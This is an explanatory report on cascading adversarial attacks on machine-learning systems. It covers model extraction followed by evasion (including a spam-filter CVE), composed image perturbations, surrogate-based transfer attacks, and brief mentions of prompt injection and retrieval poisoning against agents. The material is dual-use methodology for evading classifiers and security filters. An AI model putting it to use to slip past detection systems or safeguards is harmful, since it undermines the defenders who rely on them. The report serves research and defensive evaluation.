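# Cascading adversarial attacks in machine learning: how one attack stage prepares the next

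## What is a cascading attack?

A cascading attack on a machine-learning system is a sequence of attacks in which at least one attack uses the result of an earlier one. For example, suppose a spam filter gives every email a numerical score that outsiders can see. An attacker collects the scores of many emails and trains a model to predict them. This model is a rough copy of the filter, so the attacker can test any number of wordings on it without sending anything. When the copy lets a message through, the attacker sends that message to the real filter, expecting it to do the same.

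Two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, did this to the email protection sold by the company Proofpoint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the weakness in its public database. The entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), describes how an attacker can use the scores in Proofpoint's email headers to build a "copy-cat" classifier, then use that copy to write emails that score well. The case studies page of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, an early catalogue of attacks on machine learning, divides the attack into gathering scores, building the copy, searching for samples offline and writing emails for the real system.

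Sources disagree about how much the attack achieved. AVID (2023), the AI Vulnerability Database, records that the researchers got malicious emails past the live system undetected. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. According to the company, the copied score was an interim value that the product does not use directly to block spam, and most customers also run a second engine whose scoring changes in real time and differs for each recipient. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the point about the second engine is fair, because a copy is useful only while it resembles the filter the attacker faces.

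Proofpoint's response also shows how much the attack depended on its first step. The scores reached outsiders through bounce messages, the automatic replies a mail server sends when an address does not exist. Proofpoint told customers how to prevent these messages or remove the header containing the scores. An attacker who cannot see the scores cannot build this copy of the filter and has to go back to guessing against the live one.

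### The basic attacks and the two kinds of access

Most chains combine a small number of basic attacks. The definitions below broadly follow the taxonomy that NIST (2025) published for the field.

- Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example. The alteration is usually slight, and in a picture a person may not notice it.
- Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from, or with data that a system looks up later, in order to change its behaviour.
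- A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model. A particular trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image, sets it off.
- Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries or from other leaks.
- Membership inference works out whether a given record was in the training data. Property inference works out a general fact about that data, such as the share of one group. Attribute inference predicts a trait of an individual sample that the model was never meant to reveal, for example ethnicity from a model trained to recognise eye colour.
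- Prompt injection places instructions in content that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. It matters most for agents: language models that read outside content and act through tools such as email, files or code.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, including its architecture and parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. It says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. There is a range of gray-box settings between the two, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

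Labels such as "black-box" are used loosely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* that much of the "black-box" literature assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture. It is therefore worth checking what each attacker had access to before comparing two black-box results.

### Stages and chains

The conference slides *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML* (Pearce, 2021) describe extraction by its requirements and outcome. The attacker needs some initial data and the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, and ends up with a local copy of the model. Any attack can be described this way, so a stage is one attack within a sequence, with a condition it needs and a result it produces.

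In symbols, let stage *i* have the condition C*ᵢ* and the result R*ᵢ*. The sequence is a chain if, for some stage *i* and some later stage *j*, R*ᵢ* supplies something that C*ⱼ* requires. The spam filter case looks like this:

| Stage | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Emails with the filter's scores attached | A copy of the filter |
| Search on the copy | A copy of the filter | A message that the copy scores well |
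| Evasion of the real filter | Such a message, and the ability to send email | A delivered message, if the real filter agrees with the copy |

An earlier stage may supply only part of a condition for a later one. Anyone can send email, so the stage in the last row needs only the message from the row above it. There is also no single correct number of stages. The search and the sending could equally be counted as one evasion attack, which would make this a chain of two. The division matters when somebody quotes a success rate per stage, because dividing the same attack more finely gives more stages with different rates.

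The later attack in a cascade may also work without the earlier one, as in the pairs that Liu and colleagues study. Attribute inference can run alone, but it usually does better if the attacker first estimates how common the attribute is in the training data and uses that estimate to assemble better-balanced examples to learn from. Liu and colleagues write each attack as a function from inputs to outputs, and the assisted version of attribute inference takes property inference as an extra input. Treated as a stage, the assisted attack has a stricter condition than the plain one, and an earlier stage satisfies that condition.

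Both kinds of dependence therefore count, but a defender should distinguish between them. Blocking the extraction of the spam filter stops the offline search, whereas blocking property inference still leaves the attacker with the plain version of attribute inference, which may be harmful enough.

### What one stage hands to the next

The result that passes between stages can be an altered input, knowledge, a changed model or data store, or access.

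The most direct way for one attack stage to prepare the next is to alter the input. For example, an attacker can crop a picture and then look for a pattern of noise that fools the classifier when added to the cropped version.

When an attack stage produces knowledge, it changes only what the attacker knows about the target and leaves the target itself unchanged. The estimate used for attribute inference is an example. So is the copied spam filter, because the copy contains information about how the real filter behaves, and making it does not change the real filter.

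In some cascading attacks, the attacker first changes the model and later exploits the change. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds samples containing a trigger pattern to the training data, the model learns to respond to the pattern, and the attacker later presents an input that contains it. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. This kind of backdoor attack is already a chain of two stages, although papers usually present it as one attack.

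A data store can serve the same purpose without any change to the training. *Retrieval-augmented* systems look up documents while they run and base their answers partly on what they find. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) concerns one such system, which looks for intrusions into computer networks. If an attacker plants a text among the documents, the text has no effect until the system retrieves it, which may be long after the attacker has gone.

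Access means that one stage puts another component within the attacker's reach. Prompt Risk DB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of a case from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, describes an exercise by a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. The team used the target's own model and data to prepare adversarial inputs offline. It then reached the running model through an exposed programming interface, checked that the inputs worked there, and replayed them to evade the model. The inputs could do no harm until the team had this access. In attacks on agents, an injected instruction can similarly give the attacker access to the agent's tools.

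A defender can revoke an attacker's access, and can sometimes restore a model or data store from a clean version if someone notices the change. Knowledge is harder to take back. If an attacker has a leaked copy of a filter, the defender can't recall it and can only change the filter until the copy is out of date.

### Ensembles, repetition and accidents

Researchers often run several attacks on the same model and keep, for each input, whichever one did the most damage. This ensemble of attacks measures a model's weakness better than any single attack can, but each attack starts from the original input and uses nothing from the others. Liu and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks covering many attacks, such as ML-Doctor and SecurityNet, also ran each one individually.

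Changing the order of the attacks is a quick way to tell a chain from an ensemble. An ensemble gives the same outcome whichever attack goes first, while a chain normally breaks because, for example, an attacker can't search a copy of a model before building it. Some evaluators save computing time by running the second attack only on inputs where the first failed. This is still an ensemble, since the second attack starts from the original input and works exactly as it would alone.

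It is less clear whether repetition makes an attack cascading. Sending the same malicious prompt a hundred times is one attack with a hundred tries. But many standard attacks on images are iterative. They make a small change to the image, measure its effect, and then make the next change to the altered image. The fast gradient sign method, an early way of making adversarial examples, takes a single step, and a later version repeats that step. Each repetition uses the result of the one before, so under a literal reading of the definition, the later version would be a cascading attack with many stages.

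It seems better not to count an iterative attack as a cascade. Every step has the same method, goal and kind of condition, and a defender gains nothing from treating the fortieth step as a separate link. The same applies to black-box attacks that use each answer to choose the next query. This boundary is a matter of convenience, and drawing it elsewhere would not be a factual error.

Accidental cascading failures have no attacker. One component makes an error, the next takes it as input, and the damage grows along the way. An attacker might use the same route, but NIST's taxonomy excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without adversarial use. This report also separates accidents from attacks, because a low rate of accidental failure is weak evidence that a system will withstand an attack. Accidents depend on which inputs happen to arrive, whereas an attacker searches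 for the input that carries the error furthest.

### Does extraction followed by evasion count?

Liu and colleagues, who describe their work as the first systematic study of interactions between attacks, exclude model stealing because it essentially turns a black-box model into a white-box one, which falls outside their definition of a composition. This excludes the spam filter case, although it looks like the textbook example of a chain.

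In that definition, a supporting attack helps a main attack during its preparation, its execution or the evaluation of its output. The attacker's level of access is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker that a researcher fixes before the attack begins. On this view, extraction moves the attacker from one threat model to another, and what follows is an ordinary white-box attack. Liu and colleagues concede that this change can raise the success of many attacks, but they wanted to study combinations that leave the overall attack process unchanged.

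The argument is strongest when the attacker can copy the model exactly. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on model stealing and its defences, describes attacks that recover the precise parameters of simple models, such as logistic regression, by solving a system of equations built from the model's outputs. An attacker with those parameters effectively has white-box access.

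Most stolen models, however, are only approximations of the target. Oliynyk and colleagues describe extraction as turning black-box access to a model into white-box access to a *substitute*, while the target itself remains a black box. The attacker makes an adversarial example on the substitute, also called a surrogate model, and then has to test whether it transfers, meaning that it fools the target as well. It may not, because the attacker is relying on extracted knowledge of uncertain quality.

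The exclusion also seems inconsistent with the rest of the study. Liu and colleagues list training a surrogate model under preparation, and they give replicating the target through extraction as an example of execution. A 2019 taxonomy by Pitropakis and colleagues, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) summarises, also puts access to the model in a preparation phase. If access is part of preparation, an attack that improves access would seem to count as a supporting attack.

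The survey of model stealing also excludes some work. Oliynyk and colleagues write that attackers steal a model either to exploit the copy itself or to open up the target for further attacks, in which case the theft is an "intermediate step". They then leave out papers that use known stealing methods only as a means to something else, because such papers do not study stealing. Both exclusions are sensible choices of scope, but neither shows that the evasion is independent of the extraction's result. Extraction followed by evasion is a cascading attack because the evasion relies on that result.

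Building a substitute model counts as an attack stage only if it involves extraction from the target. NIST notes that some attackers train their substitute on the target's answers, while several papers describe training a group of substitutes without explicitly querying the target. Training a model on public data is not yet an attack, so a transfer attack that uses such a model has a single stage.

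Liu and colleagues also exclude attacks during training, because they consider it too strong an assumption that an attacker can interfere with both training and the finished model. Such attackers may be rare, but a backdoor followed by its trigger still forms a chain under the definition.

### Intrusions that begin with a manipulated model

Attackers might manipulate a language model into helping them, perhaps by disguising what they want, and then use it to break into other organisations' computers. This sequence is a chain because the break-in depends on the manipulated model, but only the first stage is an attack on machine learning. NIST's taxonomy makes the same distinction. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems and leaves attacks that resemble conventional hacking to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

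Such a case is evidence that someone could manipulate the model. The number of computers the attackers then breached depends largely on how well other people had secured them, so it does not measure how attacks on machine learning amplify one another. If the model helped without any manipulation, no stage attacked machine learning, and the episode is misuse of a tool. The Azure exercise mixes the two kinds of attack in a different order. Reaching an exposed interface is conventional security work, and the attack on machine learning, evading the running model, comes at the end.

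## How can several attacks be applied in sequence to one input?

An attacker can run one attack on a picture and then start the next attack from the altered picture. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that automatically assembles such sequences against image classifiers. In one example, a spatial attack rotates and shifts the picture, and the fast gradient sign method then slightly changes the pixels of the resulting picture.

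Each attack A has a strength ε, which limits how far it may change the picture, and a number of steps t, which is how many small adjustments it makes. A sequence of three attacks turns the original picture x into

x₃ = A₃( A₂( A₁( x; ε₁, t₁ ); ε₂, t₂ ); ε₃, t₃ )

The innermost attack in the formula runs first. The pool of attacks includes an "identity" operation that changes nothing, so the formula also covers shorter sequences and single attacks.

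### Keeping the total change within a limit

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, researchers commonly allow an attack to change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Three attacks applied in sequence, each within this limit, could change a value by a total of 24.

Mao and colleagues prevent this with a *re-projection* step between attacks. This step works out the total change from the original picture and, if the change exceeds the limit, clips or rescales it. For a limit ε on each colour value, the picture after attack *n* is

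xₙ = x + clip( Aₙ(xₙ₋₁) − x, −ε, ε )

Suppose a value can change by at most 8, and the first attack raises it by 8. If the second attack raises it by another 5, re-projection cuts the total change from 13 back to 8. If the second attack instead lowers it by 5, the total change is 3 and needs no correction. A later attack can therefore alter the change only within the limit.

A limit on how much colour values can change doesn't suit a rotation, which can alter many of them by large amounts while leaving the picture recognisable. Mao and colleagues put rotation, fog, blur and similar edits in a separate "unrestricted" group, and re-projection does not apply to them.

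### Searching for a good sequence

The full pool has 32 operations: six attacks that limit the change to each colour value, six that limit the overall size of the change, 19 unrestricted attacks, and the identity operation. The program searches each group separately. For the first group, it chooses from seven operations (the six attacks and the identity), 8 strengths and 8 step counts. That gives 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 choices for each position, and 448³, or about 90 million, sequences of three. Some of these sequences are equivalent, because the identity operation has no settings and the fast gradient sign method always takes one step.

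Mao and colleagues search the possible attack sequences with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 20 random sequences, then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones, adding 10 new sequences in each of up to 40 generations. A sequence scores well if it fools the classifier on many pictures and needs few gradient evaluations. A gradient evaluation calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and these evaluations account for most of the computation in these attacks. For CIFAR-10, they searched on 4,000 training pictures and measured the result on 10,000 test pictures.

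The choice of sequence matters a great deal. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of pictures a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The best of 100 random sequences left a robust accuracy of 52.09%, while the sequence from the genetic algorithm left 49.18%. The best single attack in the pool left 50.12% on what appears to be the same model, which would make it stronger than the best random sequence. Similarly, for models that read both text and images, *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (2025) reports that combining changes to the structure of a prompt was sometimes less effective.

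### How much the sequence adds

Mao and colleagues tested their sequences on 11 published defences. Such tests usually use AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, for comparison. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its components as two versions of projected gradient descent, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a black-box attack called Square. The table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 model with standard *adversarial training*, meaning its developers trained it on adversarial examples.

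| Attack | Robust accuracy left | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack in the pool | 50.12% | 900 |
| Best ensemble from the pool | 49.58% | 800 |
| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 4,850 |
| Searched sequence | 49.18% | 800 |

The sequence beat an ensemble with the same compute budget by 0.4 percentage points on this model, and by 0.2 to 0.9 points across the seven CIFAR-10 defences in this comparison. It beat AutoAttack by less than 0.1 points on this model and by at most 0.7 on the others. Its lead over AutoAttack was larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Robust accuracy there was 38.30% under the sequence and 40.03% under AutoAttack on one model, and 19.41% and 21.54% respectively on another.

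The effect is much larger for unrestricted attacks. Two leading defences in a contest to tell birds from bicycles kept nearly 100% accuracy against each attack in the pool on its own, but sequences of the same attacks reduced their accuracy to around zero. One sequence found by the search applies fog twice and then adds pixel noise chosen using only the model's outputs.

Re-projection explains much of this difference. It limits the total change, so a sequence and an ensemble are restricted to the same set of pictures, and the sequence's only possible advantage is a better search of that set. Without the limit, a sequence can produce pictures that none of its attacks could produce alone, such as one that is both foggy and noisy.

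In the paper's best-known result, Mao and colleagues report that applying the fast gradient sign method after a spatial attack produced a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the two. The ensemble could rotate a picture or add noise to it, but not both. The 26% difference therefore reflects the sequence's larger set of permitted changes as well as any benefit from giving the second attack a better starting point.

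### Why a start near the decision boundary helps

A classifier's decision boundary separates the pictures that get one answer from those that get another. Mao and colleagues use the earlier attacks to move the picture towards this boundary, so that a later attack has less far to move it. They cite Suya and colleagues (2020), who found that some starting points close to the boundary are better for an attack than the original picture.

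For example, suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 10 points in the classifier's scores, and each of two attacks can cut that lead by 6. Either attack alone leaves a lead of 4, so an ensemble that runs them separately fails. In sequence, the first attack cuts the lead to 4 and the second turns it into a deficit of 2. The effects of real attacks don't add up this neatly, but the example shows how two attacks that fail separately can succeed in sequence.

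The starting point also matters when re-projection caps the total change. A gradient attack makes the small change that most raises the error for the current picture, so it can get stuck where no small change helps, even though a better adversarial example exists elsewhere within the limit. A different attack follows a different path and may leave the picture somewhere the next attack can make progress. This fits Mao and colleagues' observation that combining two very similar attacks brought little improvement.

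It is hard to tell how much of the measured gain comes from passing the picture along. Mao and colleagues also keep every intermediate picture and count the attack as successful if any of them fools the model. A sequence of three therefore gets three chances and can't score worse than its strongest stage. The ensemble in the table pools its results too, so pooling alone doesn't explain the sequence's lead. But the ensemble contains three different attacks, while the searched sequence runs one attack twice with different step counts and then a second attack. A clean test would compare running the attacks in sequence with running each from the original picture, using the same attacks and settings. If repeating an attack doesn't count as a cascade, this sequence is closer to two stages than three.

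### Does the claimed speed include the search?

Mao and colleagues advertise their method as six times faster than AutoAttack. The comparison counts only gradient evaluations, 800 against 4,850, and excludes the search, which took three days on a graphics processor.

Leaving out the computation used by the search is reasonable if evaluators reuse the sequence it finds. Most of the published figures come from one sequence, which the program found on a single CIFAR-10 model and Mao and colleagues then applied to other defences. They also ran a new search for each defence, but this lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.1 points more on average, and they don't report how many gradient evaluations those sequences need. Someone testing one model would probably use more computation on a new search than the shorter attack saves. Mao and colleagues also warn that a sequence found on one defence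 is not guaranteed to work on another.

### Why the order matters

The order of two edits can change the final picture even when their settings stay the same. For example, a pixel might have a value of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One edit brightens the pixel by adding 0.3 and clips any result above 1 to 1. The other multiplies the value by 0.5 to reduce the contrast.

- Brightness first: 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, which becomes 1 after clipping, and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
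- Contrast first: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

Clipping accounts for only part of the difference, since applying the brightness change first would give 0.55 without clipping. Other pairs of edits, such as a hue shift and a saturation change, don't interact in this way. These two act on separate components of a colour, so with fixed settings they give the same picture in either order.

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues measured the effect of order in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022, revised 2023). On an ImageNet model trained to resist small pixel changes, a contrast edit followed by pixel noise fooled the model on 58.2% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, compared with 48.8% when the noise came first. Edits to hue, saturation, rotation and brightness also worked better before the noise than after it, by 3 to 8 percentage points. This is probably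 because the attack fits the noise to one exact picture, and a later edit disturbs the fit.

### Learning the order

Hsiung and colleagues combine six kinds of change: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation, and pixel noise within a small limit. These can be applied in 720 different orders, and the best order can differ from picture to picture. Their method uses gradients to learn an order, in four steps.

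1. It sets up a table of weights, with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each attack. Every row and every column adds up to 1.
2. It builds a blended picture. At each position it applies all six attacks and averages the results according to that row's weights.
3. It calculates which changes to the weights would increase the classifier's error on the blended picture, updates the weights, and rescales the table so that the rows and columns add up to 1 again.
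4. It converts the weights into a definite order by assigning each attack to one position, and then runs the real attacks in that order.

The blending is needed to calculate a gradient, because the weights can change gradually, whereas an attack's place in the order can only change in whole steps, such as from second to third.

The strength of each edit is easier to learn. A rotation, for example, has only its angle to adjust, and the method improves it in ten small steps before moving on to the next edit. Hsiung and colleagues also tried adjusting all the strengths at once. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small pixel changes, the full attack with a learned order succeeded on 95.8% of pictures when it adjusted the edits one at a time, but on only 72.0% when it adjusted them together. The researchers suggest that adjusting more numbers at once makes the problem harder.

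The learned order raised attack success by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet compared with a random order. In ten runs of the full attack on CIFAR-10, it was significantly stronger on every model.

In these experiments, the composed attack also did more damage than an ensemble of its parts could. The same CIFAR-10 model classifies 87.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. On its own, the hue attack lowers accuracy by 16.2 percentage points, brightness by 10.0, rotation by 7.5, contrast by 7.1 and saturation by 2.2. Even if every attack fooled the model on different pictures, an ensemble would lower accuracy only by the sum of these, 43.0 points, to 44.0%. The composed attack lowered it to 31.5% with a random order and 21.3% with a learned one. Most of the extra damage thus comes from combining edits in the same picture, and the learned order adds to it.

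### Training on composed changes

In *generalized adversarial training*, a defence by Hsiung and colleagues, the composed attack alters each batch of training pictures to increase the model's error, and the model then learns to classify the altered pictures correctly. The researchers start from a model that already resists small pixel changes because they found training from scratch unstable.

The table shows the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture. The last two columns use the learned order.

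| Training | No attack | Pixel noise (AutoAttack) | Five visible edits | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| On pixel noise only | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| On composed changes | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

The model trained on composed changes was three times as accurate against the five visible edits as the model trained on pixel noise alone. The model trained on pixel noise did worse against those edits than the ordinary model, so resistance to one kind of change can come with greater weakness to another. The ordinary model's zero in the last column doesn't measure the effect of composition, because pixel noise alone already fools that model every time.

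The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 5 points and accuracy against pixel noise by about 7. The model is still wrong on nearly four pictures in five when an attacker uses all six changes. On ImageNet, accuracy against all six rose from 2.8% to 11.8% after about three days of training on 64 graphics processors.

The tests also used the same six kinds of change as the training. Hsiung and colleagues claim robustness to "any combination of such attacks", but their results support this only for those six, within the ranges they chose, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees and brightness changes of up to 0.2. A defender can't infer from these results how the model would handle fog, blur or a larger rotation.

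### Newer defences against several kinds of change

Adding more kinds of attack to a model's training can weaken its resistance to others. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, worked with 21 attacks, including three kinds of pixel noise and visible edits such as fog, snow and blur. They took a model that already resisted pixel noise and trained it briefly against one attack after another. Training against most of the visible edits weakened its resistance to pixel noise, though training against pixel noise usually improved its resistance to the visible edits. The changes in robust accuracy across all the attacks they compared added up to a net loss.

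Wang and colleagues' own method trains against one attack at a time but switches often, favouring attacks that have recently improved the model without harming its resistance to others. On CIFAR-10, it raised average robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8%. A rival method that calculates every attack at every step reached 52.1% but took about 20 times as long on average across three datasets. Wang and colleagues report averages over separate attacks, so their results don't show how well the model handles an image with both fog and pixel noise.

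*StyleAT* (2026) describes a defence for face recognition that trains on such combinations. The defence edits a face visibly and then adds small pixel changes, because some established attacks that appear to make only visible edits may also introduce hidden pixel changes. Adding the pixel stage did not harm the model's resistance to an attack that makes only visible edits. This result is more encouraging than the conflicts Wang and colleagues found, although it concerns a different task and fewer kinds of change.

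*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes a training scheme by Lin and Liao (2024) in which each pass through the training data builds its adversarial images on those from earlier passes, so the images become stronger attacks as training goes on.

### How researchers now evaluate robustness

The standard test does not include composed changes. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Frontiers* that RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, still relies on AutoAttack. They criticise this test for using a single limit on the size of the change, because a model that does better than another at that limit may do worse at a slightly larger one. When they varied the limit, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking under one measure of size, and all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least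 two places under another.

Scionis and colleagues instead look for the smallest change that fools a model on each picture, and plot how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. They use an ensemble, running several attacks on each picture and keeping the smallest successful change. Like Mao and colleagues, they search in advance for a good combination of attacks, but they searched on 17 models and tested the combinations on 13 others. With a limit of 12,000 passes through the model per picture, their ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 to 13 of those 13 models, depending on how they measured the size of the change. This gives better evidence that a combination works on new defences than a search on a single model does.

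All these tests limit the size of pixel changes, so a high rank is little evidence of robustness to hue shifts, rotations or sequences of them. Hsiung and colleagues compared the rankings of ten leading CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack and under their composed attack, and found a weak correlation of 0.36 to 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, the rankings from the random-order and learned-order versions of their attack correlated even less, at 0.16. With only ten models, much of the disagreement may be noise.

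Composed edits are also harder to standardise because a limit on pixel values can't show whether an edited picture still depicts the same thing. Hsiung and colleagues let the hue shift all the way around the colour wheel, and Mao and colleagues offer example pictures as evidence that their unrestricted attacks leave the content clear. To test this with people, *SCOOTER* (2025) recruits participants online, screens them for colour blindness, and has them evaluate images from attacks that include shifts in hue and saturation.

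## How does copying a model make it easier to fool?

An attacker who copies a model can calculate the copy's gradients. Most companies that offer a model over the internet return only its answers, so outsiders can't calculate the original's gradients. The attack takes four steps.

| Step | What it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Query the target | The ability to send inputs, and some realistic inputs to start from | Inputs paired with the target's answers |
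| Train a surrogate | Those pairs, and a suitable type of model | A copy whose gradients the attacker can calculate |
| Attack the surrogate | The copy, and inputs to alter | Inputs that fool the copy |
| Attack the target | Those inputs, and access to the target | Errors by the target, if the inputs transfer |

The first two steps make up the extraction stage, and the last two make up the evasion stage.

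### Copying a simple model exactly

A logistic regression model with *d* input features reports a confidence *p* that an input *x* belongs to a class:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here *w* is a list of *d* weights and β is a constant, and both are secret. Rearranging the formula gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + β

The attacker chose *x* and can see *p*, so each query gives one linear equation. Normally, *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all the secret values. With two features, for example, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) reveal β, β + w₁ and β + w₂.

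Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used such equations to copy models on Amazon's machine-learning service. They also copied decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions about their features, on the BigML service. BigML returned a confidence score with each answer, and the score often differed between the tree's end points. By changing one feature at a time and watching the score, they could find where the tree split.

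The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Copying each Amazon model took 278 to 1,485 queries and cost at most 15 cents, while copying two BigML trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, so they did not steal any customer's model.

Any input that fools an exact copy also fools the original. Tramèr and colleagues therefore call extraction a stepping stone to evasion, though they measured the quality of the copies, not evasion itself. Near-exact copying takes more queries as models grow. Using only class labels, they needed an average of 108,200 queries to copy small neural networks with about 99% agreement on test inputs.

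### Copying a model well enough to fool it

An attacker who only wants to fool the target can manage with a much worse copy. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the label the target gives each image. The attacker collects about 100 realistic images, asks the target to label them, and trains a first surrogate. From each image *x* with label *y*, the attacker then makes a new one:

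x′ = x + λ · sign( ∂F_y / ∂x )

F_y is the surrogate's score for label *y*, and λ is the step size. The formula moves every pixel slightly in the direction that most affects this score, because the attacker learns more from a query where the answer is likely to vary. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains the surrogate, and the process repeats. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, but the surrogates learned nothing useful from it.

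The number of queries doubles with each round, so *n* starting images need n × 2^r queries after *r* rounds. To slow this growth, the attacker can expand only a fixed number of randomly chosen images after the first few rounds. With 100 starting images, ten rounds then take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that had trained a classifier on handwritten digits they uploaded. They started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad and sent MetaMind 6,400 queries. The resulting surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the adversarial examples generated with it fooled MetaMind. Starting from 150 digits in a standard test set raised the success rate to 84.24%. By the doubling formula, that attack would have taken 9,600 queries.

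Attacks on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively, after 800 queries, with logistic regression as the surrogate. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) repeats these two figures, so it is not a second test of them.

The rates are high partly because of the test conditions. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, though people could still read the digits. The rates also include digits the classifiers would have got wrong without an attack, about 8% for Amazon and Google and 5% for MetaMind.

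The targets were also simpler than readers might expect from the companies' names. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that customers trained models on the Google service with their own data. Google's Cloud Vision service was already trained on large amounts of the company's data. Papernot and colleagues therefore fooled their own digit classifier on Google's platform, which is weaker evidence about Google's own image recognition models.

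### Copying commercial translation systems

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), Wallace, Stern and Song attacked translation systems that Google, Bing and Systran had trained themselves. They sent the systems about 4.5 million English sentences and trained surrogates on the German output. They estimated that the data for such a copy could cost as little as $10.

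The copies translated almost as well as the originals. On BLEU, a 100-point score for how closely a translation matches a human one, Bing's system scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4.

The researchers then used the copies to make two kinds of adversarial example. One altered a few words of a sentence so that a chosen word in the translation became its opposite. The other turned a sentence into nonsense that still produced the original translation, which could be offensive or threatening. The table shows the share of successful attacks on each copy that also worked on the real system.

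| Target | Word replaced by its opposite | Nonsense input |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 23.0% | 11.0% |

These rates are far below those for digits, and they leave out attacks that failed on the copy. Against Google, the first kind of attack fooled the copy on 87.5% of sentences, and 22% of those successes transferred, so it worked on about 19% of all sentences.

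Even this low rate can be enough for an attacker who can discard failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues also searched for phrases that would disrupt the translation of any sentence. One phrase made Bing leave out the text that followed it in 76 of 100 test sentences.

To measure how much copying helped, Wallace and colleagues also made adversarial examples on a translation model trained on public data, without using Google's answers. Of these, 8.8% transferred to Google's system. Examples made on the copy transferred about twice as often.

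We can't infer from these 2016 and 2020 results how often the chain succeeds against the language and vision-language models of 2026. Current models are much larger and answer open-ended requests, so copying all their behaviour would probably take far more queries. But an attacker may need to copy only one narrow behaviour, such as which requests a model refuses, and can start from a publicly available model. We would need tests on current models to know which of these matters more.

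### Why adversarial examples transfer

A simple calculation for a linear target shows why a rough copy can be enough. Suppose the target's lead for the correct class is w·x + b, where *w* gives a weight to each pixel. An attacker who knows *w* lowers the lead fastest by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. The lead then falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

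An attacker with a surrogate uses the surrogate's signs instead. Let *a* be the share of the target's total weight on pixels where the two models' signs agree. The changes to those pixels help the attacker, and the changes to the rest do harm, so

fall in the lead = ε × (2a − 1) × Σ|wᵢ|

If the signs agree only by chance, *a* is about one half and the changes cancel out. If *a* is 0.7, the attack has 40% of the effect it would have with full knowledge. The attacker can make up for this by changing each pixel 2.5 times as much, which may help explain why transferred attacks on images often need large changes.

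Gradients have signs even in nonlinear models such as neural networks, and Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the target's gradients with those of nine surrogates. A statistical test gave strong evidence that the signs were not independent. The signs agreed most often in the centre of the image, where the digits are.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. With 10,000 images, such a test can detect even a slight correlation. Its score also did not predict success. The surrogate with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate, perhaps because it had the same architecture as the target.

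The copy and the target can be different types of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks, logistic regression, decision trees and other kinds of classifier. This helps an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the target is.
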